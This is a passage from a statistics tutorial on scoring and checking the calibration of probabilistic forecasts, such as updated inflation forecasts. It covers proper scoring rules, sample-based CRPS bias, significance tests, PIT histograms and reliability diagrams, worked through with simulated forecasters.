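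The interval score makes the trade-off easier to see. The overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals are 0.68 units narrower, but its penalties for misses are 1.12 higher.

### The distance from the best possible score

The expected gap between a forecast's score and the score of the true distribution is called a divergence. In the notation used for proper scores, where Q is the true distribution and P the stated one, it is

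d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q).

Under a strictly proper rule, it is zero if P equals Q and positive otherwise. For the log score, writing out the two averages gives

d(P, Q) = ∫ q(y) (−ln p(y)) dy − ∫ q(y) (−ln q(y)) dy = ∫ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) dy,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the CRPS, the divergence is the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, integrated over all values.

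In the running example, the average divergence under the log score is 0.347 nats each for the evidence-ignoring and prior-ignoring forecasters and 0.153 nats for the overconfident one. The evidence-ignoring forecaster's divergence equals ½ ln 2, the amount of information the report carries about the outcome, because that forecaster uses none of it.

Evaluators cannot calculate these divergences for real forecasts because S(Q, Q), the score of the true distribution, is known only in artificial examples. S(Q, Q) depends on how predictable the outcome is given the evidence.

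Suppose an evaluator observes an average log score of 1.226 after the update. This score could come from the overconfident forecaster or from a correct forecaster who received a noisier report, with a noise variance of 2.12 instead of 1. The evaluator can't tell which from the average score alone, so an absolute score can't establish that an updated distribution is calibrated.

A log score also depends on the units of measurement. If the evaluator measures inflation in percentage points instead of units of 0.2 points, every density becomes five times as high and every log score falls by 1.609, so the correct forecaster's average becomes −0.537. The differences between forecasters' scores stay the same.

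A common response is to report a skill score, the share of a reference forecast's penalty that the new forecast removes. For updates, the natural reference is the forecast made before the evidence. The correct update then has a CRPS skill of 29% and the overconfident one 28%. These percentages still don't show how close either update is to the best possible one, because reaching 100% would require knowing the outcome in advance. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. For yes-or-no events scored with the squared error, the incentive to misreport fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

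### Scoring samples

If a model reports samples, the simplest way to calculate its CRPS is to treat them as the whole distribution. With draws x₁ to xₘ, this ordinary estimator is

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the double sum runs over all m² pairs. On average it is higher than the CRPS of the distribution behind the draws. In m of the pairs, a draw meets itself and the distance is zero. The other m(m − 1) pairs each have an expected distance of E|X − X′|. The second term therefore averages ½(1 − 1/m) E|X − X′| instead of ½ E|X − X′|, and the estimator comes out too high by

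E|X − X′| / (2m).

The fair estimator removes the bias by dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². Waghmare and Ziegel give a more general form of this estimator.

The bias is large enough to change which forecaster scores better. For the correct forecaster, E|X − X′| is 0.798, so with ten draws the ordinary estimator averages 0.399 + 0.040 = 0.439. That is worse than the overconfident forecaster's exact CRPS of 0.409, and slightly worse than the 0.437 that forecaster averages with ten draws. A narrower distribution has a smaller E|X − X′| and therefore a smaller bias. In this example, the ordinary estimator ranks the overconfident forecaster first on average when both report the same number of draws, from two to eleven.

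Selecting or training models on such scores will push the models towards overconfidence. With ten draws, a correctly centred normal forecast gets its best expected score at a standard deviation of 0.58, although the correct value is 0.71. Ten draws is realistic for language models, since each draw can require a full run of research and reasoning.

The ordinary estimator is still correct if a reader will use the ten values literally as the forecast. The fair estimator is the right choice if the draws stand in for a distribution that the evaluator wants to assess. However, it assumes that the draws are independent, which is unlikely when a language model lists all ten values in a single answer. It can also be very noisy for a single case. With only two draws, it gives a perfect score of zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are.

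Log scores are harder to compute from samples, because a finite set of values has no density. The evaluator has to estimate one, usually by placing a small bell curve, called a kernel, on each draw and averaging the curves. The width of the kernel then affects the score. Suppose the evaluator has a very large number of draws and uses normal kernels with a standard deviation of 0.5, which add 0.25 to the variance of every forecast. The overconfident forecaster's variance rises from 0.25 to the true value of 0.5, so it gets the best possible log score of 1.072. The correct forecaster's variance rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its score worsens to 1.108.

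Quantiles also have to be converted to a density for scores that need one. Izbicki and Rodrigues interpolated between quantiles to get a cumulative distribution and used its slope as the density. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict distributions from tables, also interpolated the cumulative distribution, then cut it into bins of equal width. Without such smoothing, two equal quantiles would imply an infinite density. The benchmark used the unsmoothed forecasts for the CRPS and energy scores, which don't need a density.

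If the forecast is a set of samples, another option is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 ln σ, where μ and σ are the forecast's mean and standard deviation. It ranks normal forecasts exactly as the log score does and is proper for any forecast with a finite variance. But it ignores the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and spread, according to the scoringrules documentation.

### Testing whether a difference is real

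Average scores vary by chance, so the evaluator needs to know whether an observed difference could be luck. The comparison should be paired. For each case i, subtract one forecast's score from the other's on the same outcome:

dᵢ = S(Pᵢ, yᵢ) − S(P′ᵢ, yᵢ).

Some months are hard for every forecaster, and subtracting one forecast's score from the other's removes this shared difficulty. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, which is usually large and positive when both forecasts are scored on the same outcome.

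Pairing the scores can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. With paired scores and independent cases, a test at the 5% level needs about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that the correct forecaster's CRPS is better than the overconfident one's. If the evaluator scored each forecaster on a separate set of months, the test would need about 15,000 months for each. With the log score, the numbers are about 170 and 830. Izbicki and Rodrigues deliberately left the correlation between paired scores out of their significance tests, which made a significant difference harder to find.

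The Diebold–Mariano test, named after two economists, is the standard method for forecasts made over time. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here d̄ is the average of the n differences, γ₀ is their variance, γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. V is γ₀ for one-month-ahead forecasts, and it also includes covariances up to eleven months apart for overlapping twelve-month-ahead forecasts. If the two forecasts have equal expected scores, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The approximation requires the average difference and the covariances to be stable over time, which may not hold if the model changes halfway through.

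For updates, the two forecasts are usually the same model's distributions before and after the evidence. The correct forecaster needs only about 33 independent cases for an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement in log score. The overconfident forecaster's update also improves its average score, but it needs about 316 cases for the same chance. The test can reject the hypothesis that the two forecasts are equally good on average, but it doesn't check whether either is calibrated.

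A statistically insignificant result can mislead in the other direction. The forecaster who ignores the prior has an expected improvement of exactly zero, so more data won't make the test more likely to detect one. The update is still badly wrong, in a way that other checks can detect.

### When scoring rules disagree

Every strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even unlimited data won't remove these differences. Suppose we add a cautious forecaster to the running example who states N(x/2, 1), which has the correct mean and twice the correct variance. This forecast's expected log score is 1.169, better than the overconfident forecaster's 1.226, but its expected CRPS is 0.413, worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.409. The rankings differ because the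 log score penalizes halving the variance more than doubling it, while the CRPS penalizes doubling it more.

Gneiting and Raftery found the same difference in 16,015 forecasts of sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, so they looked for the multiple of the runs' standard deviation that gave the best average score. The best multiple was 2.41 under the log score and 1.62 under the CRPS, so tuning by the log score would give distributions about 50% wider. Under two improper rules, the best multiples were 0.05 and 0.02, which would concentrate each forecast almost entirely around a single value.

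Scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize a few large errors relative to many small ones. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) illustrate this with the energy score, whose formula raises distances to a power β between 0 and 2. For forecasts that put all their probability on one value, the score is the average of the errors after each is raised to the power β, and lower scores are better. In their example, one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while a second is exactly right except in a fifteenth of cases, where it is off by 2. With β = 0.2, the first model scores 0.63 and the second 0.08, so the second is rated much better. At the limiting value β = 2, the scores are 0.01 and 0.27, so the first is rated better.

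How much this changes the ranking of real models depends on how different the models are. The *ScoringBench* results of 8 September 2026 cover 51 models on 101 datasets. The table gives the average rank of some of these models under three measures. A rank of 1 would mean first place on every dataset. Root-mean-square error measures the accuracy of a single predicted value, not the whole distribution.

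| Model | CRPS | Score of the 90% interval | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Tabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 32.0 | 33.7 | 23.2 |

The same three models lead under all three measures (the third model, another fine-tuned version of RealTabPFN-2.5, isn't in the table), but the order changes further down. TabICLv2 ranks above the version of RealTabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on squared error under the CRPS and the interval score, but below it on root-mean-square error. In their other paper, Landsgesell and colleagues found that rules based on densities correlate more strongly with each other than with rules from the energy-score family, which includes the CRPS. A log score and a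 CRPS are therefore a more informative pair than two energy scores with different powers. Rankings can disagree much more than they do in this table. Landsgesell and colleagues cite 2013 work by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rankings from the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15.

A conformal wrapper uses a model's past errors to adjust its distributions so that its intervals have the right coverage across all cases combined. In the last row of the table, applying one to TabICLv2 made its average rank under the interval score far worse. Correcting overall coverage can remove much of the information a model's distributions carry about individual cases.

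Average ranks depend on which models are compared, so they are hard to interpret outside their own table. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a newer model with an average CRPS rank of 2.85 among 53 methods, ahead of TabPFN-3 on 85 of the 101 datasets. TabPFN-3 has an average rank of 7.6 in that comparison, compared with 8.7 in another. To judge an update, the evaluator needs the paired differences in the scores themselves.

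Landsgesell and colleagues recommend choosing a scoring rule based on which errors matter for the application, and they cite the argument that forecasters should know the rule in advance. For updated forecasts, an evaluator worried about overconfidence has reason to use the log score as the main measure and add the pinball loss at extreme quantile levels. If the forecast consists of only a few samples, the fair CRPS is safer, because a log score would depend heavily on the evaluator's choice of kernel.

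## Checking uniformity and interval coverage

An average log score of 1.226 can come from the overconfident forecaster or from a correct forecaster with a noisier report. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking where outcomes fell within each forecast distribution. Outcomes land in the tails more often than the overconfident forecaster stated, but as often as the correct forecaster stated, however noisy the report is.

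### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). In the opening example, the model's updated forecast had a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. If inflation comes in at 3.3%, the PIT is 0.983, because the forecast gave a 98.3% chance of inflation at 3.3% or less.

If the forecast is right, the PIT is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose Y follows F, and F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any u between 0 and 1,

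P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of F, so an evaluator can pool PITs from narrow and wide forecasts, or from forecasts of different quantities. A forecaster whose PITs are uniform is probabilistically calibrated.

Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform to Pearson's 1933 work, although most authors cite Rosenblatt's 1952 paper. Dawid proposed it as a check on forecasts in 1984. The check needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, as the principle in Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* requires.

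Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, used the PIT to test whether forecast densities were correct, because different scores can rank the same forecasts differently. They showed that no ranking of two wrong densities will suit every user, but that every user does at least as well with the correct density as with any other. They also proved that when each forecast correctly uses all earlier outcomes, the PITs are independent as well as uniform, because each PIT is uniform whatever the earlier outcomes were.

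Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series whose volatility rises and falls in clusters. They estimated its overall distribution from the first half and used that as the forecast for every period in the second half. The PITs looked almost perfectly uniform, but their squared distances from the mean were correlated over time because the forecast ignored the changes in volatility. *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration* (2021), a post on Diebold's blog, repeats the point that uniformity is only half of the check. However, even ideal forecasts made k periods ahead can have PITs that are correlated up to k − 1 periods apart.

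### Discrete outcomes, samples and quantiles

The proof fails if the outcome can take only a few values. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of no interest rate cuts this year, 30% of one and 20% of two. F(y) can then only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, even if the probabilities are right. The randomised PIT fills the gaps:

PIT = F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value below y, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the bank cuts once, the PIT is a random value between 0.5 and 0.8. That happens 30% of the time and the interval is 0.3 long, so the PITs spread evenly. Gneiting and Ranjan credit this version to Brockwell and extend it to forecasts that vary from case to case. For counts, F(y−) is F(y − 1), or 0 if the count is zero, as *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023) explains.

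The random draw makes the result slightly different each time. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) instead spreads each case evenly over its interval. In a histogram with ten bins, a year with one cut would add a third of a case to each of the three bins between 0.5 and 0.8.

Published inflation figures are discrete too. A figure of 3.0% covers values from 2.95% to 3.05%, and the model's updated distribution puts 28% of its probability in that range. The evaluator should draw the PIT value at random between F(2.95%) = 0.36 and F(3.05%) = 0.64, instead of recording the midpoint, 0.5, every time.

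If the forecast is a set of m samples, the evaluator ranks the outcome among them:

rank = 1 + the number of draws below the outcome,

choosing at random if there are ties. If the outcome and the draws come independently from the same distribution, all m + 1 ranks are equally likely. With ten draws, each rank should occur in 1/11 of cases, or 9.1%. A chart of these frequencies is a rank histogram, which three groups of meteorologists proposed independently in 1996 and 1997. Every bin must hold the same number of ranks. Sorting 11 ranks into ten bins would put two of them in one bin and create a false spike.

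The range from the lowest to the highest of ten draws contains the outcome only 82% of the time (9/11), even if the distribution is correct. That range needs 19 draws to be a 90% interval. The draws must also be independent, because correlated draws give uneven ranks even when they come from the right distribution (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021, *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*).

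To check a quantile, the evaluator counts how often outcomes fall at or below it. For the 10th percentile, this should happen 10% of the time. If a model reports its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, they divide the outcomes into four groups, which should hold 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of them.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals stated at a given probability. It can hide a bias because it combines misses below the interval with misses above it. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1) and a forecaster always states a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.12. The 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, but 9% of outcomes fall below them and only 1% above. An evaluator should therefore count the misses on each side separately.

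### Reading a PIT histogram

A PIT histogram shows the share of PITs in each of several equal bins, usually 10 or 20. The table gives the long-run shares for three faulty updates in the running example. The cautious forecaster states twice the correct variance, and the biased one states the correct variance but a mean that is always half a unit (0.1 percentage points) too high.

| Forecaster | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
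|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | Flat |
| Overconfident | 18.2% | 14.2% | 18.2% | U |
| Cautious | 3.5% | 28.0% | 3.5% | Hump |
| Biased upwards | 28.3% | 15.7% | 2.3% | Slope |

In a sloped histogram, tall bars on the left mean that outcomes fell low within the forecasts, so the forecasts were too high. When Diebold and colleagues forecast their simulated series with N(0, 1), the histogram instead had a bump in the middle and raised ends, because the series had more values near zero and more extreme values than a normal distribution.

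Gneiting and Ranjan summarise spread with the variance of the PIT, which is 1/12, or 0.083, for a uniform distribution. The variance is 0.116 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.054 for the cautious one. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe a reliability index, which adds up the gaps between each bar and its expected height. With ten bins, the overconfident forecaster's index approaches 0.33 as the number of cases grows. With only 100 cases, though, chance alone gives a correct forecaster an average index of about 0.24, so the index is hard to interpret without a comparison for the same sample size.

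A U-shape can also come from conditional bias, where forecasts are too high in some situations and too low in others, as Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. It therefore doesn't prove that the stated variance is too small. Suppose a forecaster states N(x, 1/2), which has the variance of the correct update but moves all the way to the report. The errors have variance 1, twice the stated amount, so the PIT histogram is identical to the overconfident forecaster's. Doubling the stated variance would flatten the histogram, but the forecast would then be N(x, 1), which ignores the prior and still has the wrong centre.

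Errors in the recorded outcomes can also produce a U-shape, as Hamill noted. If the recorded outcomes contain independent errors with half the variance of a correct forecast, that forecast's 90% intervals contain only 82% of the recorded outcomes. This could easily happen with first estimates of economic growth, which statistics offices later revise.

### Why cumulative plots are safer

A histogram's appearance depends on how the values are binned. Säilynoja and colleagues plotted the same 250 values twice, with a 95% interval for the height of each bar. Every bar stayed inside its interval with 20 bins, but some fell outside with 50. Even if the forecasts are perfect, about one bar in 20 will fall outside a 95% interval by chance.

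A cumulative plot needs no bins. For each z between 0 and 1, it shows the share of PITs at or below z, which should be close to z. For a correct forecaster with N independent cases, the number at or below z follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability z. In 100 cases, that forecaster will usually have between 5 and 16 PITs at or below 0.1, while the overconfident forecaster will average 18.

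An interval that is right for one point is too narrow for a whole curve, which has many chances to stray outside. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore calculate simultaneous bands, which contain the entire curve in 95% of uniform samples. Their simulation method works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of points z between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate many samples of N uniform values and calculate each sample's cumulative curve.
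3. For each sample, find the grid point where the curve is furthest into the tail of its binomial distribution, and record twice that tail probability.
4. Find the value γ that 5% of the recorded numbers fall below. At each grid point, draw the binomial interval that leaves out a probability of γ/2 on each side.

They recommend subtracting the diagonal, so that a calibrated forecaster's curve stays near zero and small gaps are easier to see. The overconfident forecaster's curve rises about 8 percentage points above zero near z = 0.1 and falls about 8 points below it near z = 0.9. Unlike a single test statistic, the plot shows where the forecasts fail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses only the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, is also relatively insensitive in the tails. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) adopts the plot with simultaneous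 bands as its standard test of uniformity.

These bands assume independent PITs. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, studied a common case where this is false. Researchers often calculate each observation's PIT from a model fitted to all the other observations. These models share nearly all their data, so the PITs are dependent and their curve varies less than the bands allow. A badly calibrated model can then stay inside the bands. Tesso and Vehtari instead test each point separately, combine the results with a method that allows for dependence, and colour the parts of the curve that look wrong.

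Correlation over time can cause the opposite error. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated reliable forecasts in which neighbouring cases had a correlation of 0.7. The rank histogram for one sample of 1,000 cases had a clear slope that suggested a bias, though they acknowledge that this sample was somewhat extreme. For real weather forecasts, they resampled whole blocks of about three months and plotted how much the height of each bar varied.

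### What the four forecasters' PITs show

The PIT check easily detects the overconfident forecaster. The forecaster's errors have variance 1/2 but the stated variance is 1/4, so the errors are typically √2 times as large as stated. A 90% interval extends 1.645 stated standard deviations each way, which is 1.645/√2 = 1.163 actual standard deviations. Because the errors are normal, the interval contains 75.5% of outcomes. Similarly, the 50% intervals contain 36.7% and the 99% intervals contain 93.1%.

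The other three forecasters have exactly uniform PITs, although two of them update wrongly. The evidence-ignoring forecaster always states N(0, 1), and outcomes do follow N(0, 1) across all cases. The prior-ignoring forecaster states N(x, 1), whose cumulative distribution at y is Φ(y − x). Since X = Y + noise,

PIT = Φ(Y − X) = Φ(−noise).

The noise and its negative both follow N(0, 1), so the PIT is uniform by the same proof as before. This forecaster's 50%, 90% and 99% intervals all have the right coverage, so these checks will never reveal a fault, however much data we collect.

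The prior-ignoring forecaster passes the PIT check because its stated variance matches the size of its errors. The check doesn't test whether those errors were predictable from the report. This forecaster is too high after high reports and too low after low ones, and the two errors cancel when an evaluator pools all the cases. Tests that condition on the report can separate them.

### Other wrong forecasts that pass

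Gneiting and colleagues give a classic example of a forecaster whose forecasts are always wrong but whose PITs are uniform. The outcome follows N(μ, 1), where μ varies from case to case. Their "unfocused" forecaster sees μ, then flips a coin to choose between N(μ + 1, 1) and N(μ − 1, 1), and forecasts an equal mixture of the chosen distribution and N(μ, 1).

To see why the PIT is uniform, measure everything from μ. The upward and downward forecasts have the cumulative distributions

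A(z) = ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z − 1)] and B(z) = ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z + 1)].

Replacing z with z − 1 in B(z) gives B(z − 1) = A(z), and p denotes this shared value. After an upward shift, the PIT is at most p if the outcome is at most z, which has probability Φ(z). After a downward shift, the PIT is at most p if the outcome is at most z − 1, which has probability Φ(z − 1). Each shift happens half the time, so the PIT is at most p with probability ½[Φ(z) + Φ(z − 1)] = p, as uniformity requires.

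In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the unfocused forecaster's 50% and 90% intervals contained 50.1% and 90.1% of outcomes. This forecaster's average log score was 1.53, compared with 1.41 for the forecaster who stated N(μ, 1). A score can therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the PIT histogram.

In Hamill's example, a chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. Although all three students are wrong every time, the cumulative distribution of their pooled PITs is never more than 0.0032 from uniform, according to Gneiting and colleagues. Even with 10,000 cases, the standard error in the middle of a cumulative plot is 0.005, so an evaluator would be unlikely to notice this deviation.

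### Comparing the average forecast with the outcomes

Marginal calibration is a different check that catches some of these forecasters. A forecaster is marginally calibrated if the average of the stated cumulative distributions equals the distribution of outcomes:

E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every value y.

The evaluator averages F(y) over all cases, subtracts the share of outcomes at or below y, and plots the difference against y. The difference should stay near zero. If the forecasts are samples, pooling an equal number of draws from each case gives the average distribution.

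In the running example, the reports follow N(0, 2), because the variances of the outcome and the noise add. The prior-ignoring forecaster centres its forecast on x, so its average forecast is normal with variance 2 + 1 = 3. The correct forecaster centres its forecast on x/2, which has variance 1/2, and states a variance of 1/2, so its average forecast has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

| Forecaster | PIT | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average forecast | Average stated chance of inflation above 3.2% |
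|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Uniform | 90% | N(0, 1) | 2.3% |
| Evidence-ignoring | Uniform | 90% | N(0, 1) | 2.3% |
| Prior-ignoring | Uniform | 90% | N(0, 3) | 12.4% |
| Overconfident | U-shaped | 75.5% | N(0, 3/4) | 1.0% |

Inflation exceeds 3.2% in 2.3% of months. The prior-ignoring forecaster, on average, assigns this more than five times that probability because it takes every extreme report at face value. The unfocused forecaster also fails this check, because its average forecast has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2.

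The evaluator must average probabilities, not quantiles, because averaging quantiles would pass the prior-ignoring forecaster and fail the correct one. The prior-ignoring forecaster's 95th percentile is x + 1.645, which averages 1.645 across all reports and so matches the 95th percentile of the outcomes. The correct forecaster's 95th percentile averages only 1.163.

Marginal calibration isn't enough either. Suppose a forecaster reverses the sign of every report x and states N(−x/2, 1/2). The average forecast is still N(0, 1), but the 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues use a similar sign-reversed forecaster to show that a forecast can be marginally calibrated without having uniform PITs.

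The two checks together rule out much more than either does alone. Suppose a forecaster states N(bx, v) for some fixed b and v. The errors have variance 1 − 2b + 2b², so uniform PITs require v to equal that amount. Marginal calibration requires 2b² + v = 1. Substituting the first condition into the second gives 4b² = 2b, so b must be 0 or 1/2. Neither check can distinguish the forecaster who ignores the evidence (b = 0) from the correct one (b = 1/2).

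### Several quantities at once

Forecasts for several quantities can each have uniform PITs even if the model is wrong about how the quantities move together. Suppose errors for May and June inflation have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, but the model treats them as independent. Each month's 90% intervals have the right coverage, but the model's 90% intervals for the sum of the two months contain only 82% of outcomes, and those for the difference contain 98%.

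The general method is to reduce each list of values to one number with a pre-rank function, then rank the outcome's number among those of the draws. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, show that almost any function works, and recommend simple ones that each test one feature. For example, the mean of the values tests the overall level, and their variance tests how much they differ. If the quantities have different units, an evaluator can rescale them using past data.

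More elaborate functions are meant to test everything at once, which makes their histograms harder to read. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared four of them on simulated forecasts of ten quantities. One counts how many members of the set are no larger than a given member in every quantity. It failed to detect forecasts that were too wide or too narrow, because one member is rarely no larger than another in all ten quantities. Another averages the ranks of the separate quantities, so a forecast that is too high for some and too low for others can look calibrated. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend checking each quantity separately first, then using several functions.

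## Testing calibration given the forecast and given the evidence

Errors that cancel in pooled checks can show up when an evaluator compares outcomes among cases with similar forecasts or similar evidence. In the running example, grouping by forecast is enough to expose the prior-ignoring forecaster. The evidence-ignoring forecaster states the same distribution every month, so the evaluator also needs the reports to expose its error.

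### Grouping cases by what the forecaster stated

In symbols, auto-calibration means that P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every value y. Because forecasters rarely state the same curve twice, Gneiting and Resin also study weaker properties that group cases by a single number from the curve:

- A forecast is threshold calibrated if P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every threshold t. Among all the months in which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of inflation at or below 3%, for example, inflation is at or below 3% in 70%.
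- A continuous forecast is quantile calibrated if P(Y ≤ q | q) = α for every level α, where q is the stated quantile at that level. Among all the months with a stated 90th percentile of 3.2%, inflation is at or below 3.2% in 90%.

Auto-calibration implies both properties, and each of them implies one of the pooled checks. Averaging the threshold condition over all cases gives E[F(t)] = P(Y ≤ t), which is marginal calibration. Averaging the quantile condition gives P(Y ≤ q) = α at every level, which means uniform PITs, or probabilistic calibration. The order of strength is therefore

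auto-calibration ⇒ threshold calibration ⇒ marginal calibration,

auto-calibration ⇒ quantile calibration ⇒ probabilistic calibration.

The last step in the second line assumes that every stated cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast for three possible outcomes that is quantile calibrated but doesn't have uniform PITs. For continuous forecasts, threshold and quantile calibration coincide under some technical conditions.

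None of these implications holds in reverse. In another of their examples, a forecaster states one of three distributions, each a third of the time. Suppose the three outcomes are a central bank cutting, holding or raising its interest rate.

| Stated chance of cut, hold, raise | True chance of cut, hold, raise |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

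Both columns average a third for each outcome, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. The randomised PITs are also uniform. They fall below 0.25 in 25%, 10% and 40% of cases for the three forecasts, which averages 25%, and the same calculation gives 50% below 0.5 and 75% below 0.75. But the first forecast gives a hold a 25% probability, when the true figure is 10%.

Grouping by threshold doesn't reveal the fault either. The first and second forecasts both give a 75% chance of "cut or hold", and the true chances, 60% and 90%, average 75%. The evaluator can find the fault by tabulating outcomes separately for each of the three forecasts.

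The faults in the running example are easier to find. When the report points to 3.2%, the prior-ignoring forecaster gives inflation an 84% chance of exceeding 3.0%, but inflation exceeds 3.0% only half the time. When the overconfident forecaster gives inflation a 10% chance of exceeding a threshold, inflation exceeds it 18% of the time, and when the forecaster gives a 1% chance, this happens 5% of the time. The evidence-ignoring forecaster is auto-calibrated, so it passes every check that uses only forecasts and outcomes.

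Grouping cases by stated variance and comparing it with the variance of their outcomes can make a correct forecaster look miscalibrated. The correct forecaster always states a variance of 1/2, but the outcomes across all those cases have a variance of 1 because the forecast mean changes from month to month. Gneiting and Resin show that even a perfect forecast can fail this kind of comparison. The evaluator should instead compare the stated variance with the squared errors around the stated mean, or check coverage within each group. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses the second method, sorting cases into bins by predicted uncertainty and testing each bin.

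### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares what the forecaster stated with what it should have stated given that forecast. For the mean, the horizontal axis shows the stated mean and the vertical axis shows the average outcome among cases with that stated mean. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In the running example, the forecaster that ignores the prior states a mean of x when the average outcome is x/2, so its points lie on a line of slope 1/2.

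With real data, almost every stated mean is different, and the evaluator has to pool neighbouring cases. To avoid choosing bins, Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts go with outcomes that are at least as high on average. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best such fit:

1. Sort the cases by the stated value and treat each as its own group, with its outcome as the group's value.
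2. Find two neighbouring groups where the one with the higher forecasts has the lower value.
3. Merge them and use the average of all their outcomes as the new value.
4. Repeat until the values never fall, then plot them against the stated values.

Take five months of inflation forecasts, in per cent:

| | Month A | Month B | Month C | Month D | Month E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mean | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
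| Outcome | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Recalibrated mean | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The outcomes in A and B are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them and gives both the average, 2.6%. It merges D and E the same way, giving both 3.0%. For quantiles, it uses the matching quantile of the pooled outcomes instead of their average. For a threshold, it codes each outcome as 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

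With a finite sample, the curve will stray from the diagonal even if the forecaster is perfect, so Gneiting and Resin add bands that show how far it would typically stray for a calibrated forecaster. For a threshold, the evaluator can simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities and rerun the algorithm on each simulated set. For means and quantiles, they resample the forecast errors, which they call crude because it assumes that the errors don't depend on the forecast.

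The assumption that outcomes rise with forecasts can also fail. If a forecaster reverses the sign of every report, high forecasts go with low outcomes, and the algorithm pools nearly everything into a flat line. The evaluator would see that the forecasts are unreliable but not that reversing them would recover useful information.

### Splitting the score

The recalibrated values also show how much of a forecaster's average penalty comes from miscalibration. Let S be the average score of the original forecasts, S_rc the score after recalibration, and S_mg the score from stating the same value every time, taken from the overall distribution of outcomes. Then

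S = (S − S_rc) − (S_mg − S_rc) + S_mg = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the penalty that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on a constant forecast, so it measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

For the five months above, the mean squared error is 0.0320. It is 0.0080 after recalibration and 0.0464 for a constant forecast of 2.84%, the average outcome. The error therefore splits into 0.0240 − 0.0384 + 0.0464. These estimates make the recalibrated forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the algorithm fitted them to the same five outcomes. Estimated miscalibration can't be negative, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get a positive value. The evaluator should therefore compare the estimate with values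 from simulated calibrated forecasts.

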